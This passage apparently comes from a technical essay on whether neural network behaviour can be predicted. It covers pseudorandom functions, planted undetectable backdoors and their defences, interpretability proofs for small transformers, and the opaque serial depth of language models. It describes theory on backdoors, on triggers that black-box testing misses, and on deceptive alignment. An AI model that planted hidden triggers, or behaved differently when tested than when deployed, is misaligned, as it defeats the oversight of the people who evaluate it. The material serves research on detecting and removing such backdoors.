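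The discrete logarithm problem also exists for elliptic curve groups, where it had seemed to take exponential time. Satoru Kanno (菅野), in *「ECDSA が破られた」は本当か* ("Has ECDSA really been broken?"), describes three new subexponential algorithms for curves, two randomised and one deterministic. Kanno worked through the deterministic one for P-256, a widely used curve. A single stage of it takes far more computation than the entire standard attack, so the usual estimate of about 2¹²⁸ steps still holds.

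A more serious uncertainty comes from unpublished results. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI stated jointly that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies write that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. Those standards are designed to withstand quantum computers, which could solve factoring and discrete logarithms efficiently if large enough.

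The joint statement omits the affected systems, the methods, the computation an attack requires and the dates of the discoveries. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, infers from official advice that the problem lies in elliptic curves and not in RSA, the best-known system based on factoring. The statement does not confirm this. If Wang is right, a Naor–Reingold function built on a 256-bit curve may be insecure, while the version modulo a large prime may be unaffected. Until the companies or the government publish more, outsiders can't tell which discrete-logarithm or factoring assumptions still hold in practice.

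The researchers did publish their results on lattices. In November, Anthropic released a quantum algorithm for module lattices, whose extra algebraic structure makes cryptography faster. A panel of cryptographers examined the algorithm in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Its running time for a fixed number of components of size n is n^O(log n), which grows much more slowly than an exponential. But CIRG estimates that attacking even the smallest standard versions would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the standards use components of size 256 to 1,024, and the speed-up appears only at much larger sizes.

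Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers, and none at all on unstructured lattices. Others have slightly improved the classical attacks on structured lattices. *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (2026) proves a running time of 2^O(n/ln ln n) under certain conditions. For n = 1,024, ln ln n is only about 1.9, so the improvement is tiny even before counting the constant factor. In *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, Smart (2026) derives another such attack from the ETH methods but does not claim it is practical.

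The quantum result matters more for the lattice-based functions in TC0, because they also use structured lattices. If the algorithm covers their parameters, they no longer have the very strong security that the natural-proofs argument needs, at least against quantum observers. None of these published attacks runs in polynomial time on an ordinary computer.

Cryptographers have misjudged the difficulty of problems before. *Beyond LWE* (2026) recounts how, in 2022, a polynomial-time attack run on an ordinary computer broke SIKE, a candidate in the fourth round of NIST's selection. It also describes an error in the other direction, when Chen announced an efficient quantum algorithm for LWE in April 2024 but withdrew the claim the same month after two researchers found a mistake.

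The argument about prediction needs only one secure candidate in TC0. The candidates are based on discrete logarithms, factoring, structured lattices and cipher-like designs, so breaking one would not defeat the argument. The argument would fail if someone broke all of them or found an efficient way to learn every function in TC0.

### Training and hidden keys

If a pseudorandom function is secure, training cannot find suitable weights from inputs and outputs alone. Training on examples is an efficient learning procedure, so a trained network that predicted new outputs better than chance would break the function's security. The network could memorise a million examples, but these are a negligible fraction of the 2¹²⁸ possible inputs.

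Cryptography can't explain every failure of training. In the experiments described earlier, transformers also failed to learn parity, which has no secret to protect.

Training the network on a pseudorandom function's intermediate results would help it learn the function, but those results would also reveal the key, so anyone who saw them could learn the function too. In the toy function, for example, the running exponents for the input 101 are 3, 15 and 30. Dividing 15 by 3 and 30 by 15 gives 5 and 2, which are two of the secret numbers.

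These arguments concern a key that somebody chose in advance. They don't settle whether training could produce a pseudorandom function that nobody specified, for example in the wrong answers a network gives to lists longer than it can handle. Such answers might pass every statistical test researchers try and still follow a simple rule, as the exponents in the toy function do.

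## A network with a planted trigger

Whoever builds a network can make it behave normally except on rare inputs that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Researchers call such a hidden change a backdoor and an input that activates it a trigger. Unlike the key of a pseudorandom function, which affects every output, this key affects almost none of the network's outputs.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on applications it has kept aside, but this won't reveal whether the company knows how to turn any rejection into an approval by slightly changing the application.

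### Undetectability theorems

The paper defines a backdoor as a pair of procedures. The first trains a classifier and also returns a secret key. The second uses the key to change a given input slightly so that the classifier gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable, relative to some honest training procedure, if no polynomial-time observer can tell the backdoored classifiers from honestly trained ones noticeably better than by guessing. A black-box observer can only submit inputs and see the outputs, while a white-box observer can also read the weights.

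| Observer | Models covered | Assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black-box | classifiers from any training procedure | one-way functions exist |
| White-box | random Fourier features, one hidden layer | certain lattice problems are hard, even for quantum computers |
| White-box | random ReLU features, one hidden layer | planted cliques are hard to detect |

A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to invert, and such functions exist if and only if pseudorandom functions do. The black-box theorem also guarantees that, without the key, even someone with the altered classifier's full description can't efficiently find an input on which it differs from the original. But they may be able to tell from the description that the classifier was altered.

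The white-box theorems show how to hide even that, but only in a much narrower set of models. In a random-feature model, the first layer's weights are random and stay fixed, and training fits only the output stage. The altered first layer's weights come from a slightly different distribution. If the assumption holds, no efficient test can tell the two distributions apart.

The lattice assumption concerns arbitrary lattices, while Anthropic's quantum algorithm attacks structured ones. CIRG writes that other findings by Anthropic strengthen the theoretical foundation for cryptography based on unstructured lattices.

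The planted clique problem starts with a random graph in which each pair of points is linked with probability one half. Someone may have added links to make a chosen group of points completely connected, and the task is to tell whether this happened. In a graph with a million points, chance almost never produces a completely connected group of 40, so an exhaustive search would expose a planted group of 100. But according to *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026), nobody knows a polynomial-time method for groups that grow more slowly than √n. *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (November 2026) still based public-key encryption on a version of the assumption that no such method exists.

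Neither kind of theorem is about trained transformers. The black-box theorem can start from a transformer classifier, but it concerns only the classifier's inputs and outputs, and the altered version needn't resemble anything that training produces. The white-box theorems cover one hidden layer of random weights. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept because developers normally go on to train all the layers. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) extends white-box undetectability to deep networks and calls a 2024 extension to some language models far from practical.

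### Verification in constant depth

The black-box theorem relies on digital signatures. Anyone can check a signature with the public key, but producing a valid signature requires the secret key. The altered classifier has to check signatures within its own computation, and a shallow network may not have enough depth to do that.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues observe that any signature scheme can be converted into one whose verification consists of many small checks, each on a constant number of bits, followed by one large AND. The small checks can all run at once, so the depth stays constant however long the signature is. This puts verification in AC0, and therefore TC0, without any threshold gates. They conclude that a network of depth d needs depth at most max(c, d) after the trigger is planted, for some fixed constant c. For one lattice-based scheme, they give a verification network of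 depth 4, although some of its units compute sines.

Constant-depth transformers with enough blank tokens can compute everything in AC0, so a transformer with suitable weights can compute the check too. Low serial depth therefore doesn't rule out a trigger that no efficient search can find.

### Right on almost every input

Suppose that one input in 2¹²⁸ activates the trigger. The clean network then predicts the altered one almost perfectly on typical inputs, and any method that predicts the clean network with little compute works almost as well on the altered one. A trillion random tests would have about a 3 in 10²⁷ chance of revealing the difference. The trigger can change the average of a yes-or-no output by at most 2⁻¹²⁸, so the clean network's average is also an almost perfect estimate of the altered network's.

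Property prediction can still fail completely. Suppose the clean network never approves an applicant without income, but the altered one does on a trigger. The correct answer to "does this ever happen?" is then no for the first network and yes for the second, even though the two agree on practically every test. Sampling methods for rare outputs don't solve this problem, because they have to reach the output to count it.

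An observer can also know that a trigger exists without being able to find one. Someone who reads the weights and recognises a signature check knows that valid signatures exist, which is enough to answer the property question. In the models that the white-box theorems cover, an efficient observer can't even tell whether a trigger exists.

If an honest training procedure produces classifiers whose answers never change when the input changes slightly, no efficient test can certify this from the weights. Such a test would accept the honest classifiers and reject altered ones, and white-box undetectability rules out any efficient way to tell them apart. A planted weakness can also require a much smaller change to the input than a natural one. For inputs with d numbers, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues compare natural changes of size about √d with planted ones of size d^ε for a small ε. With d =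 10,000 and ε = 0.1, these sizes are 100 and about 2.5.

Test results can mislead even when the trigger isn't astronomically rare, because it may be much more common in use than in testing. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) analyses models whose behaviour depends on a hidden feature of the context. Suppose this feature appears in one test input in a billion but in one real input in a hundred. A million tests would then have a 99.9 percent chance of missing it entirely, while a million uses would include about 10,000 inputs with the feature. The paper concludes that black-box testing alone can't give worst-case guarantees for such models. Its lower bounds concern the worst possible constructions, and it notes that practical defences exploit weaknesses in particular constructions.

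### Which function classes can be defended

A defender who can't tell whether a network contains a trigger might still recognise one when it arrives as an input. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, turn this into a game about a class of functions with yes-or-no outputs:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function from the class.
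2. Chance draws the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses an altered function from the same class. It must differ from the clean one on the trigger, but on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either the clean function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and must say which. The defender can read the function's full description.

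The trigger in step 2 must be drawn at random. If the attacker could choose it, the clean and altered functions could swap roles, and no defender could win reliably.

With unlimited computation, the outcome depends almost entirely on the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of outputs. The defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is the larger of one half and 1 minus a quantity proportional to the VC dimension times ε.

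The defender's winning strategy is to predict the suspect function's output on the given input and compare the prediction with the actual output. To make the prediction, the defender trains a new function on random examples labelled by the suspect one. Some examples may have altered labels, so the defender keeps each sample small, repeats the process with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. For a VC dimension of 1,000 and an ε of one in a million, a sample of 200,000 examples has at most a one-in-five chance of containing an altered label. With enough votes, the defender then provably has at least a 98.5 percent chance of winning.

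No such defence works for the network that stores a billion arbitrary bits. Its class has a VC dimension of a billion, and flipping one bit changes one output in a billion, so the product of the two is 1. A random table with one randomly chosen bit flipped is still a random table, so the defender can only guess whether a bit was flipped.

The voting strategy can take exponential time. For defenders limited to polynomial time, Christiano and colleagues prove three results:

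- If an efficient algorithm can learn every function in a class from examples, the class is efficiently defendable.
- The converse fails, at least in an idealised setting where all programs can consult the same random function. There, a class can contain functions so different from each other that the attacker has no valid alteration to choose, although no efficient algorithm can learn them.
- The class of all polynomial-size circuits is not efficiently defendable if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Such obfuscation rewrites circuits so that no efficient observer can tell which of two equivalent circuits the rewritten one came from.

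Neither assumption in the third result is among those refuted in 2026. But the result concerns circuits of unrestricted depth, and the paper left open whether circuits of logarithmic depth are efficiently defendable. Circuits of that depth can compute transformers with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision, so the theorem doesn't rule out an efficient defence for them. If TC0 contains pseudorandom functions, though, learning can't provide a general efficient defence.

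Decision trees show that reading the mechanism can be much faster than learning. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf 20 checks deep receives about one input in a million, so in a tree with 1,000 leaves fewer than 0.1 percent of inputs get that deep. Suppose an altered tree differs from the clean one on at most one input in 2⁴⁰. The trigger's depths in the two trees must add up to at least 40, since otherwise the trees would differ on more inputs. The random trigger is almost never 20 deep in the clean tree, so it is almost always at least 20 deep in the altered one. A defender can therefore flag every input that gets that deep in the altered tree, which takes no more work than running the tree once.

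Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic. Extending it beyond trees isn't straightforward. In logical formulas, looking for gates that receive unusual combinations of inputs can fail. Thomas Read found an altered formula whose output differs from the clean one's on a single input, yet on random inputs each of its gates receives every combination at least one time in eight. The unusual event is visible only after rewriting the formula.

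The paper is motivated by an analogy with deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system learns to cooperate only when it detects signs of training. The analogy is imperfect because training has no attacker who must work with a random trigger. Defences based on learning are also less convincing against deceptive alignment, since a similar learning process would have produced the problem. But developers can inspect the whole training process, and the defender in the game can't.

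### Removing a trigger without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes methods that remove a backdoor without detecting it, and compares them to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them. The methods build on an older technique for correcting programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts modulo 100 but is wrong on a random 15 percent of inputs. To compute 17 + 25, we draw a random number, say 60, and use the program to compute 17 + 60 and 25 − 60. If the program is right, it returns 77 and 65, and adding these with the program gives 42. All three answers are right about 61 percent of the time, so repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely.

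The method uses a network that is correct on most inputs to get the correct answer on any chosen input. It needs a task, such as multiplying permutations from A5, in which the answer for one input follows from the answers for random others. The random factors that He and colleagues used to disguise a hard list also work against the trigger, because the network then receives only uniformly random lists, which almost never contain it.

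For classifiers, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues require the output to be essentially what a clean model would give, where the defender chooses the distribution of clean models independently of the suspect one. Whoever planted the trigger then has almost no influence on the result. The defender can check the suspect model's average accuracy on random samples, so the only security assumption concerns the true labels. The paper proves that removal is possible when these labels are close to one of the following:

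- **A linear function.** The number of queries doesn't grow with the number n of input variables, and the defender needs no labelled examples, whereas learning the function afresh takes on the order of n. But errors can grow by a factor of 20n. With 1,000 variables, guaranteeing an error of at most 1 requires a suspect model that is within 1/20,000 on most inputs. A second method reduces the growth to about n^0.9 if the noise in the true labels isn't malicious.
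- **A polynomial of degree k.** The error can grow by a factor of order (nk²)ᵏ.
- **A "Fourier-heavy" function.** This is a weighted sum of parities with no very small weights. The class includes shallow decision trees, and the method returns a complete clean model instead of correcting one input at a time.

These guarantees hold even if the attacker chooses the input, unlike those in the game with a random trigger. They don't extend to language models, because nobody has shown that the right answers for a language model have such a simple form. The method replaces the suspect network's output on a trigger with a safer one, but doesn't predict what the original output would be.

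Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues had already proposed averaging a network's outputs over randomly shifted copies of the input. This neutralises triggers that change the input by much less than the random shifts do, provided the true answers vary smoothly. But Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues point out that an attacker can corrupt the whole neighbourhood of one input. Their own methods instead query points from the entire distribution.

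More recent theoretical work concerns broader conditions under which defence is possible. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) builds on a result that, for Gaussian inputs, efficient algorithms can learn, even from imperfect labels, classes of functions whose outputs rarely change when the input changes slightly. It examines whether every such robust function has a good approximation that is both robust and easy to compute.

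How the trigger got into the network also matters. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) considers attackers who can only add misleading examples to the training data. The network must learn the trigger rule from those examples, so the rule belongs to a learnable class, and a defender who observes enough triggers can reconstruct it. This argument doesn't cover a trigger that someone writes directly into the weights. When a defender can't collect representative triggers, the paper recommends removing the backdoor without detecting it first.

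## Small trained transformers whose algorithm is known

For a few small transformers, researchers know both the task and the algorithm the network learned. Solving the task directly predicts the network's answers with far less work than running a forward pass, but it gives much less information about the network's exact probabilities, its errors and the weights that the known algorithm doesn't use.

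### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. The network has about 226,000 weights, with vectors of length 128, four attention heads and 512 neurons in its feed-forward layer. It was trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs.

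The network represents each number as a position on a circle, like a dial with 113 marks. At frequency 14, each unit moves the hand 14 marks, so the number 50 moves it 700 marks, which is six full turns and 22 marks. The number 80 moves the hand to mark 103. Adding the two positions gives 125 marks, or one full turn and 12 marks. The correct answer is 50 + 80 − 113 = 17, which also moves the hand to mark 12.

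The embedding stores the cosine and sine of each number's angle. The attention and feed-forward layers combine them with the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and its counterpart for sines. The last matrix then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the difference between its angle and x + y, which is 1 when the two angles agree.

One frequency isn't enough to separate the answers clearly. The number 25 is 8 more than 17, and 8 units at frequency 14 are 112 marks, only one short of a full turn, so 25 gets a score of 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores from five frequencies:

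| Answer | 14 | 35 | 41 | 42 | 52 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 17 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 25 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.4 |
| 33 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.6 |

These totals give the five frequencies equal weight. On that basis, no wrong answer scores above 2.6.

Direct calculation takes at most three operations: adding the numbers, comparing the sum with 113, and subtracting 113 if necessary. A forward pass takes about 550,000 operations, even if the network computes only what the output at the last position depends on. The ratio grows with the modulus because the network scores every possible answer.

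### Matching the answer and matching the scores

The network's loss on the roughly 8,900 pairs left out of training is 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct answer. A single wrong answer would add at least 0.69 to the sum and raise the average to about 8 × 10⁻⁵. The network therefore gets all of these pairs right, so ordinary addition predicts its choice on each of them.

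Predicting all 113 scores for a pair takes slightly more work. Nanda and colleagues fitted one weight to each of the five cosine waves. The resulting formula depends only on a + b − c, where c is a possible answer, so a table of 113 numbers contains every score it can give. The formula accounts for 95 percent of the variance in the network's scores, so its typical error is about 22 percent of their standard deviation.

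The formula is also better at addition than the network, with a loss of 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. It gives wrong answers a probability of about one in 21 million, compared with about one in 4 million for the network. The difference is negligible when predicting the network's answer, but the formula's estimate of how often a random draw from the network's probabilities would be wrong is about five times too low.

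The unexplained part comes from components that the method doesn't need. Simple curves of a single frequency explain more than 85 percent of the variation in 433 of the 512 neurons, and replacing those neurons with the curves raised the loss by only 3 percent. When the researchers removed everything but the five frequencies from the scores, the loss fell by 70 percent, so the other components had made the network's predictions slightly worse.

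The same network was much harder to predict earlier in training. It first memorised its training pairs and did badly on the others. It learned to add new pairs only after about 10,000 rounds of training, a delayed change that researchers call grokking. Before that, ordinary addition would have predicted its answers on the memorised pairs but on few others, although the network had the same serial depth throughout.

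Finding the algorithm a network has learned can depend on how researchers order the numbers they analyze. In two-layer networks that add modulo 23, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports that each neuron has one active frequency and that fitted curves match the weights almost perfectly. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the way multiplication modulo 113 had seemed to use every frequency at once to the order in which researchers had put the numbers.

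Multiplying nonzero numbers modulo a prime is equivalent to adding exponents, as in the threshold circuit for the Naor–Reingold function. When analysed by exponent, the multiplication network also has only a few frequencies. Ordinary multiplication could predict the network's answers before anyone found this pattern, but only the pattern explains why the weights produce them.

### Proofs of accuracy

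For modular addition, we can check a predictor by running the network on all 12,769 input pairs, which takes about 7 billion operations. Checking every input soon becomes infeasible as inputs get longer, because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with length. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to prove from the weights that a network is accurate, without running it on every input.

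"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" reports on 151 one-layer transformers trained to pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92 percent of the roughly 16.8 million possible lists. Each network has a single attention head and no feed-forward layer. The head's score for a number rises by about 1.24 per unit, so a number gets about 3.4 times the attention of a number one smaller. In the list 20, 7, 19, 3, 20 gets about 77 percent of the attention and 19 gets nearly all the rest. The head copies the numbers it attends to into the output, so 20 gets the highest output score.

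A proof here consists of a calculation on the weights and a general argument that the result can never exceed the network's true accuracy. Its length is the number of operations in the calculation. The researchers compared 102 strategies, including these:

| Proof strategy | Estimated operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run every list | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 0.9992 |
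| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 0.953 |
| Also group the smaller numbers and assume the worst | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 0.702 |
| The same, with a cruder treatment of sums | 2²¹ | 0.349 |
| The same as the 0.702 proof, with rougher approximations | 2²¹ | 0.283 |

The second strategy works because attention computes a weighted average. For example, if the network is right on the lists that contain 40, end in 7 and have only 5s elsewhere, and on the same lists with 12s in place of the 5s, it must also be right when 5s and 12s appear together.

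The shorter proofs group all numbers well below the largest and assume the least favourable one, rather than checking each possible third number. Some also replace the 64-by-64 table of attention scores with its main trend, which is that larger numbers get more attention. This trend is about 620 times as strong as the next pattern.

Minimizing two terms of a sum separately can make a lower bound on the sum much looser. Suppose one term is −10 in case A and 0 in case B, while the other is 10 in case A and 0 in case B. The sum is always 0, but the two minimums add up to −10. Moving the component that depends only on the case from one term to the other before taking the minimums avoids this loss. That change raised the average bound from 0.349 to 0.702 with about the same amount of computation.

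Gross and colleagues measured understanding by how few free parameters a proof leaves unexplained. They found that shorter proofs went with more understanding but usually gave looser bounds. A proof that runs every list leaves about 2³⁰ parameters unexplained, one that checks lists with three numbers leaves 2¹⁴, and the shorter proofs leave 2¹² or 2¹³. The quality of the explanation also affected the bounds. Among proofs that kept only the main trend in the attention table, bounds were tighter for networks that followed the trend more closely. The researchers also tried their approach on another 604 networks, with lists of various lengths.

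A bound of 0.702 guarantees that taking the largest number predicts the network's answer on at least 70 percent of lists, but it doesn't identify those lists. Running the network on 3,000 random lists would usually give a much closer estimate of the accuracy, to within 0.1 percentage points. But the proof covers every list, including any that a sample would almost certainly miss.

### Small errors without structure

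Each simplification in a short proof leaves out small parts of the network, and the proof has to bound the resulting errors. Suppose there are 1,000 errors of size 0.01. If their signs are random, they typically add up to about 0.3. Without any information about the signs, the proof has to allow for a total of 10. Calculating the actual total would give a better bound, but the proof would no longer be short.

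The problem gets worse when errors pass through several matrices. The table of attention scores is a product of four matrices, and replacing the whole table with its main trend leaves only a small error. Simplifying each matrix separately would take less work. But if we assume the four errors combine in the worst possible way, the error bound is orders of magnitude larger than the true error, which is too loose for a useful guarantee.

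Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up in practice. They suggest replacing worst-case proofs with estimates of typical behaviour, as the Alignment Research Center has done for the average outputs of random networks. The center compares that result to the base case of a proof by induction and expects extending it to trained networks to be much harder.

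Errors that cancel also limit proofs about modular addition. The 2023 analysis described the feed-forward layer's inputs and outputs, but not how the neurons turn one into the other. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains this step in networks that add modulo 59 and always give the two numbers equal attention. The neurons approximate the area under a curve with a row of narrow rectangles, one per neuron. The exact area is proportional to the cosine that the network needs for its score.

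This explanation lets Yip and colleagues bound the approximation error for all 3,481 pairs in a single pass over the neurons. The true error is 3 to 5 percent of the area, depending on the frequency, while the proved bound is 48 to 70 percent. The proof assumes that the curve is as steep as possible everywhere and that the rectangles' errors never offset each other. Many do, but the researchers know no quick way to calculate how much.

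They also found that the network's main mechanism doesn't fully explain its scores. The area calculation multiplies each frequency's contribution by a factor that depends on the difference between the two numbers. At frequency 12, this factor is less than 0.03 when the numbers are 27 apart, so the contribution nearly vanishes. But a formula that includes the factor fits the network's scores with an R² of 0.86, compared with 0.98 for one without it. This is because most neurons also respond weakly at twice their main frequency, which helps where the main response fades.

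Not every training run produced such a regular network. In 100 of 151 networks, each neuron's input and output had the same main frequency. Within those 100, the measured errors were all below 10 percent for 82 percent of the frequencies.

For networks that multiply the elements of a group, *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) obtained informative accuracy bounds for most of the trained networks. In one example, a proof based on one explanation of a network guaranteed 100 percent accuracy, while a proof based on a rival explanation guaranteed 0 percent. A guarantee of 0 means that the proof establishes nothing about accuracy, so the rival explanation could still be correct.

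### Tiny networks without a full explanation

Some networks far smaller than these still have no full explanation. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. One family of recurrent networks, which read a list one number at a time and update a stored state, is trained to find the position of the second-largest number.

The smallest network the center describes in this family has 10 parameters and reads two numbers, so it only has to find the smaller one. On some inputs, it weights the two numbers differently by about one part in 2,048. From this the center calculated, with a handful of operations, that the network is wrong on about one in 13,000 lists. This is very close to the measured rate, and estimating the rate as precisely by running the network would take tens of thousands of runs.

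A network with 32 parameters finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5 percent accuracy. For this network, the center's estimate is about as efficient as sampling.

The next network the center studied closely has 432 parameters, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3 percent of the time. Researchers found that five of its 16 neurons approximately track quantities such as the largest number so far. Most of the other neurons have many strong connections, and the errors in the approximations grow as researchers analyze more complicated neurons. The center would consider it a major breakthrough to estimate this network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as sampling does. *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, August 2026) still presented such networks as uninterpreted.

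The network's usual answer is still easy to predict, because twelve comparisons are enough to find the second-largest of ten numbers, while the network takes more than 5,000 operations. But this method gives the wrong prediction on the 4.7 percent of lists where the network errs, and the partial explanation of the network doesn't identify those lists or the answers it gives for them.

### From known tasks to language models

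Researchers knew a short program for each of these tasks before they looked inside the network, so testing the network's accuracy was enough to justify using that program as a predictor. Nobody has a short program that continues arbitrary text as a language model does, so a similar predictor would have to be extracted from the model itself. Nanda and colleagues note that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that larger models use more circuits for harder tasks.

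A test can also cover every input to modular addition, but only a tiny fraction of the inputs a language model might receive. Even when the task is simple, a predictor that works on familiar inputs may fail on unusual ones, as with the learned shortcuts to automata.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to turn a crosscoder into a proof of a model's performance, which would avoid writing each proof by hand. A crosscoder is a second network that rewrites the vectors in many layers of a model as combinations of shared features. Experiments on a 33-million-parameter model that writes short stories gave informative bounds for single feed-forward layers, but not for the whole model.

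The difficulty is again that errors build up. Each layer's error bound is the previous layer's bound times a constant, plus a new error. If the constant were 3 and each layer added 0.01, the bound would be 0.4 after four layers and more than 2,600 after twelve.

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) examine how closely simplified replacement networks match the layers of the language model GPT-2. For inputs near a given sentence, they calculate a guaranteed upper bound on the mismatch and search for inputs that make it large. Both the bound and the largest mismatches they found grow in later layers, so the growth isn't just a weakness of the verification method. Retraining one replacement network to suit that method lowered its bound by about 90 percent. But the method can't yet track errors through the whole model, so the guarantees cover one layer at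 a time.

Some weights may play no part in a model's normal behaviour. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, study weights that connect features but are irrelevant or harmful to what the model does. Such connections can arise when a model has to represent many features in short vectors. Anthropic researchers had earlier found many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku between features that never appeared together in millions of tokens. An explanation of typical behaviour can ignore these connections, but an exact predictor can't, because an unusual input might activate both features at once.

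Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* proposes, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. It attributes much of the earlier confusion to fixable problems in network designs and analysis tools. If this is right, finding descriptions of large models may be easier than the work on tiny networks suggests. But knowing what a neuron responds to doesn't give its exact value on a given input. In the addition network, researchers had a formula for most neurons and for the whole method, yet 5 percent of the variance in the scores was still unexplained.

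## Large language models answering in one pass

Nobody can yet work out a large language model's output from a description of its algorithm, but researchers have studied its forward passes from outside. They have calculated how many sequential steps fit into one pass, tested which questions models can answer without writing anything first, and counted how often a much smaller model's next token could replace the large model's.

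### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind count the sequential steps in a pass to measure how much reasoning a model can do without writing it out. They treat some points in a computation as interpretable, such as the tokens that a model reads and writes. The opaque serial depth is the largest number of sequential steps between one interpretable point and the next, in the shallowest circuit of polynomial size. A transformer that writes a chain of thought produces a readable token after every pass, so its opaque serial depth is the depth of one pass, however long the chain gets. If the model passed on unreadable vectors instead of tokens, a chain of 1,000 steps would have an opaque serial depth about 1,000 times that of one pass.

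For Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum input lengths, calculations by hand give these upper bounds:

| Model | Parameters | Opaque serial depth, at most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1 billion | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 billion | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12 billion | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 11,662 |

The largest model has 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but is only 2.6 times as deep.

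Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, count any function of two 32-bit numbers as a single step and allow circuits of up to 10²⁶ gates. This lowers the bound for Gemma 3 1B to 1,954. By their count, an ordinary transformer with L layers, vectors of length d and S input tokens has a depth of roughly

L · (4 log₂d + log₂S + 17)

With 64 layers, vectors of length 4,096 and about a million tokens, a pass takes 64 × 85, or 5,440, steps. At least 68 of the 85 steps in each layer come from adding up long lists of numbers in pairs, so a pass has room for far fewer than 5,440 steps of reasoning.

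Among open models, depth grows roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters used per token, so a model that uses 16 times as many parameters per token is only about twice as deep. According to Sheffield and colleagues, no open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000 steps.

The count doesn't always track reasoning. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, about 12,200 steps come from repeatedly rescaling sets of 16 numbers without any learned weights, which Sheffield and colleagues regard as a flaw in their measure. The count also depends on whether intermediate text is treated as readable. DiffusionGemma is a Google model that revises a block of text over many rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* gives it a bound of 608,016 steps if its intermediate text is unreadable and 23,571 if it is readable.

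### Mathematics without written reasoning

A transformer's depth limits how much serial computation it can do in one pass. To see how trained models use that capacity, researchers ask them questions and make them answer immediately.

Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, did this with 907 mostly easy competition problems. The models saw each problem once, five times in a row, or once followed by filler, which consisted of the numbers from 1 to 300. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

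| Model | Problem once | Five copies | With filler |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2 | 51.2 | 51.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37.0 | 42.3 | 44.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 30.2 | 35.3 | 35.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20.2 | 22.4 | 20.8 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 12.1 | 13.9 | 12.9 |

Rows of dots and meaningless Latin text helped Opus 4.5 about as much as counting did, so the content of the filler hardly matters. Like the blank tokens of a padded transformer, filler allows more parallel computation but adds no serial depth. Opus 4.5 must therefore have had enough layers to solve some of these problems, but too little parallel computation without filler.

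Extra copies may also help because each position draws only on earlier ones. The model processes the start of the first copy without access to the question at the end, but every position in the second copy can draw on the whole problem.

Neither method works for every model. On generated arithmetic problems with five to seven operations, ten copies of the problem raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 53 to 68 percent, but filler (counting to 100) lowered it to 32 percent. Opus 4.5 improved from 47 percent to 60 percent with copies and 59 percent with filler.

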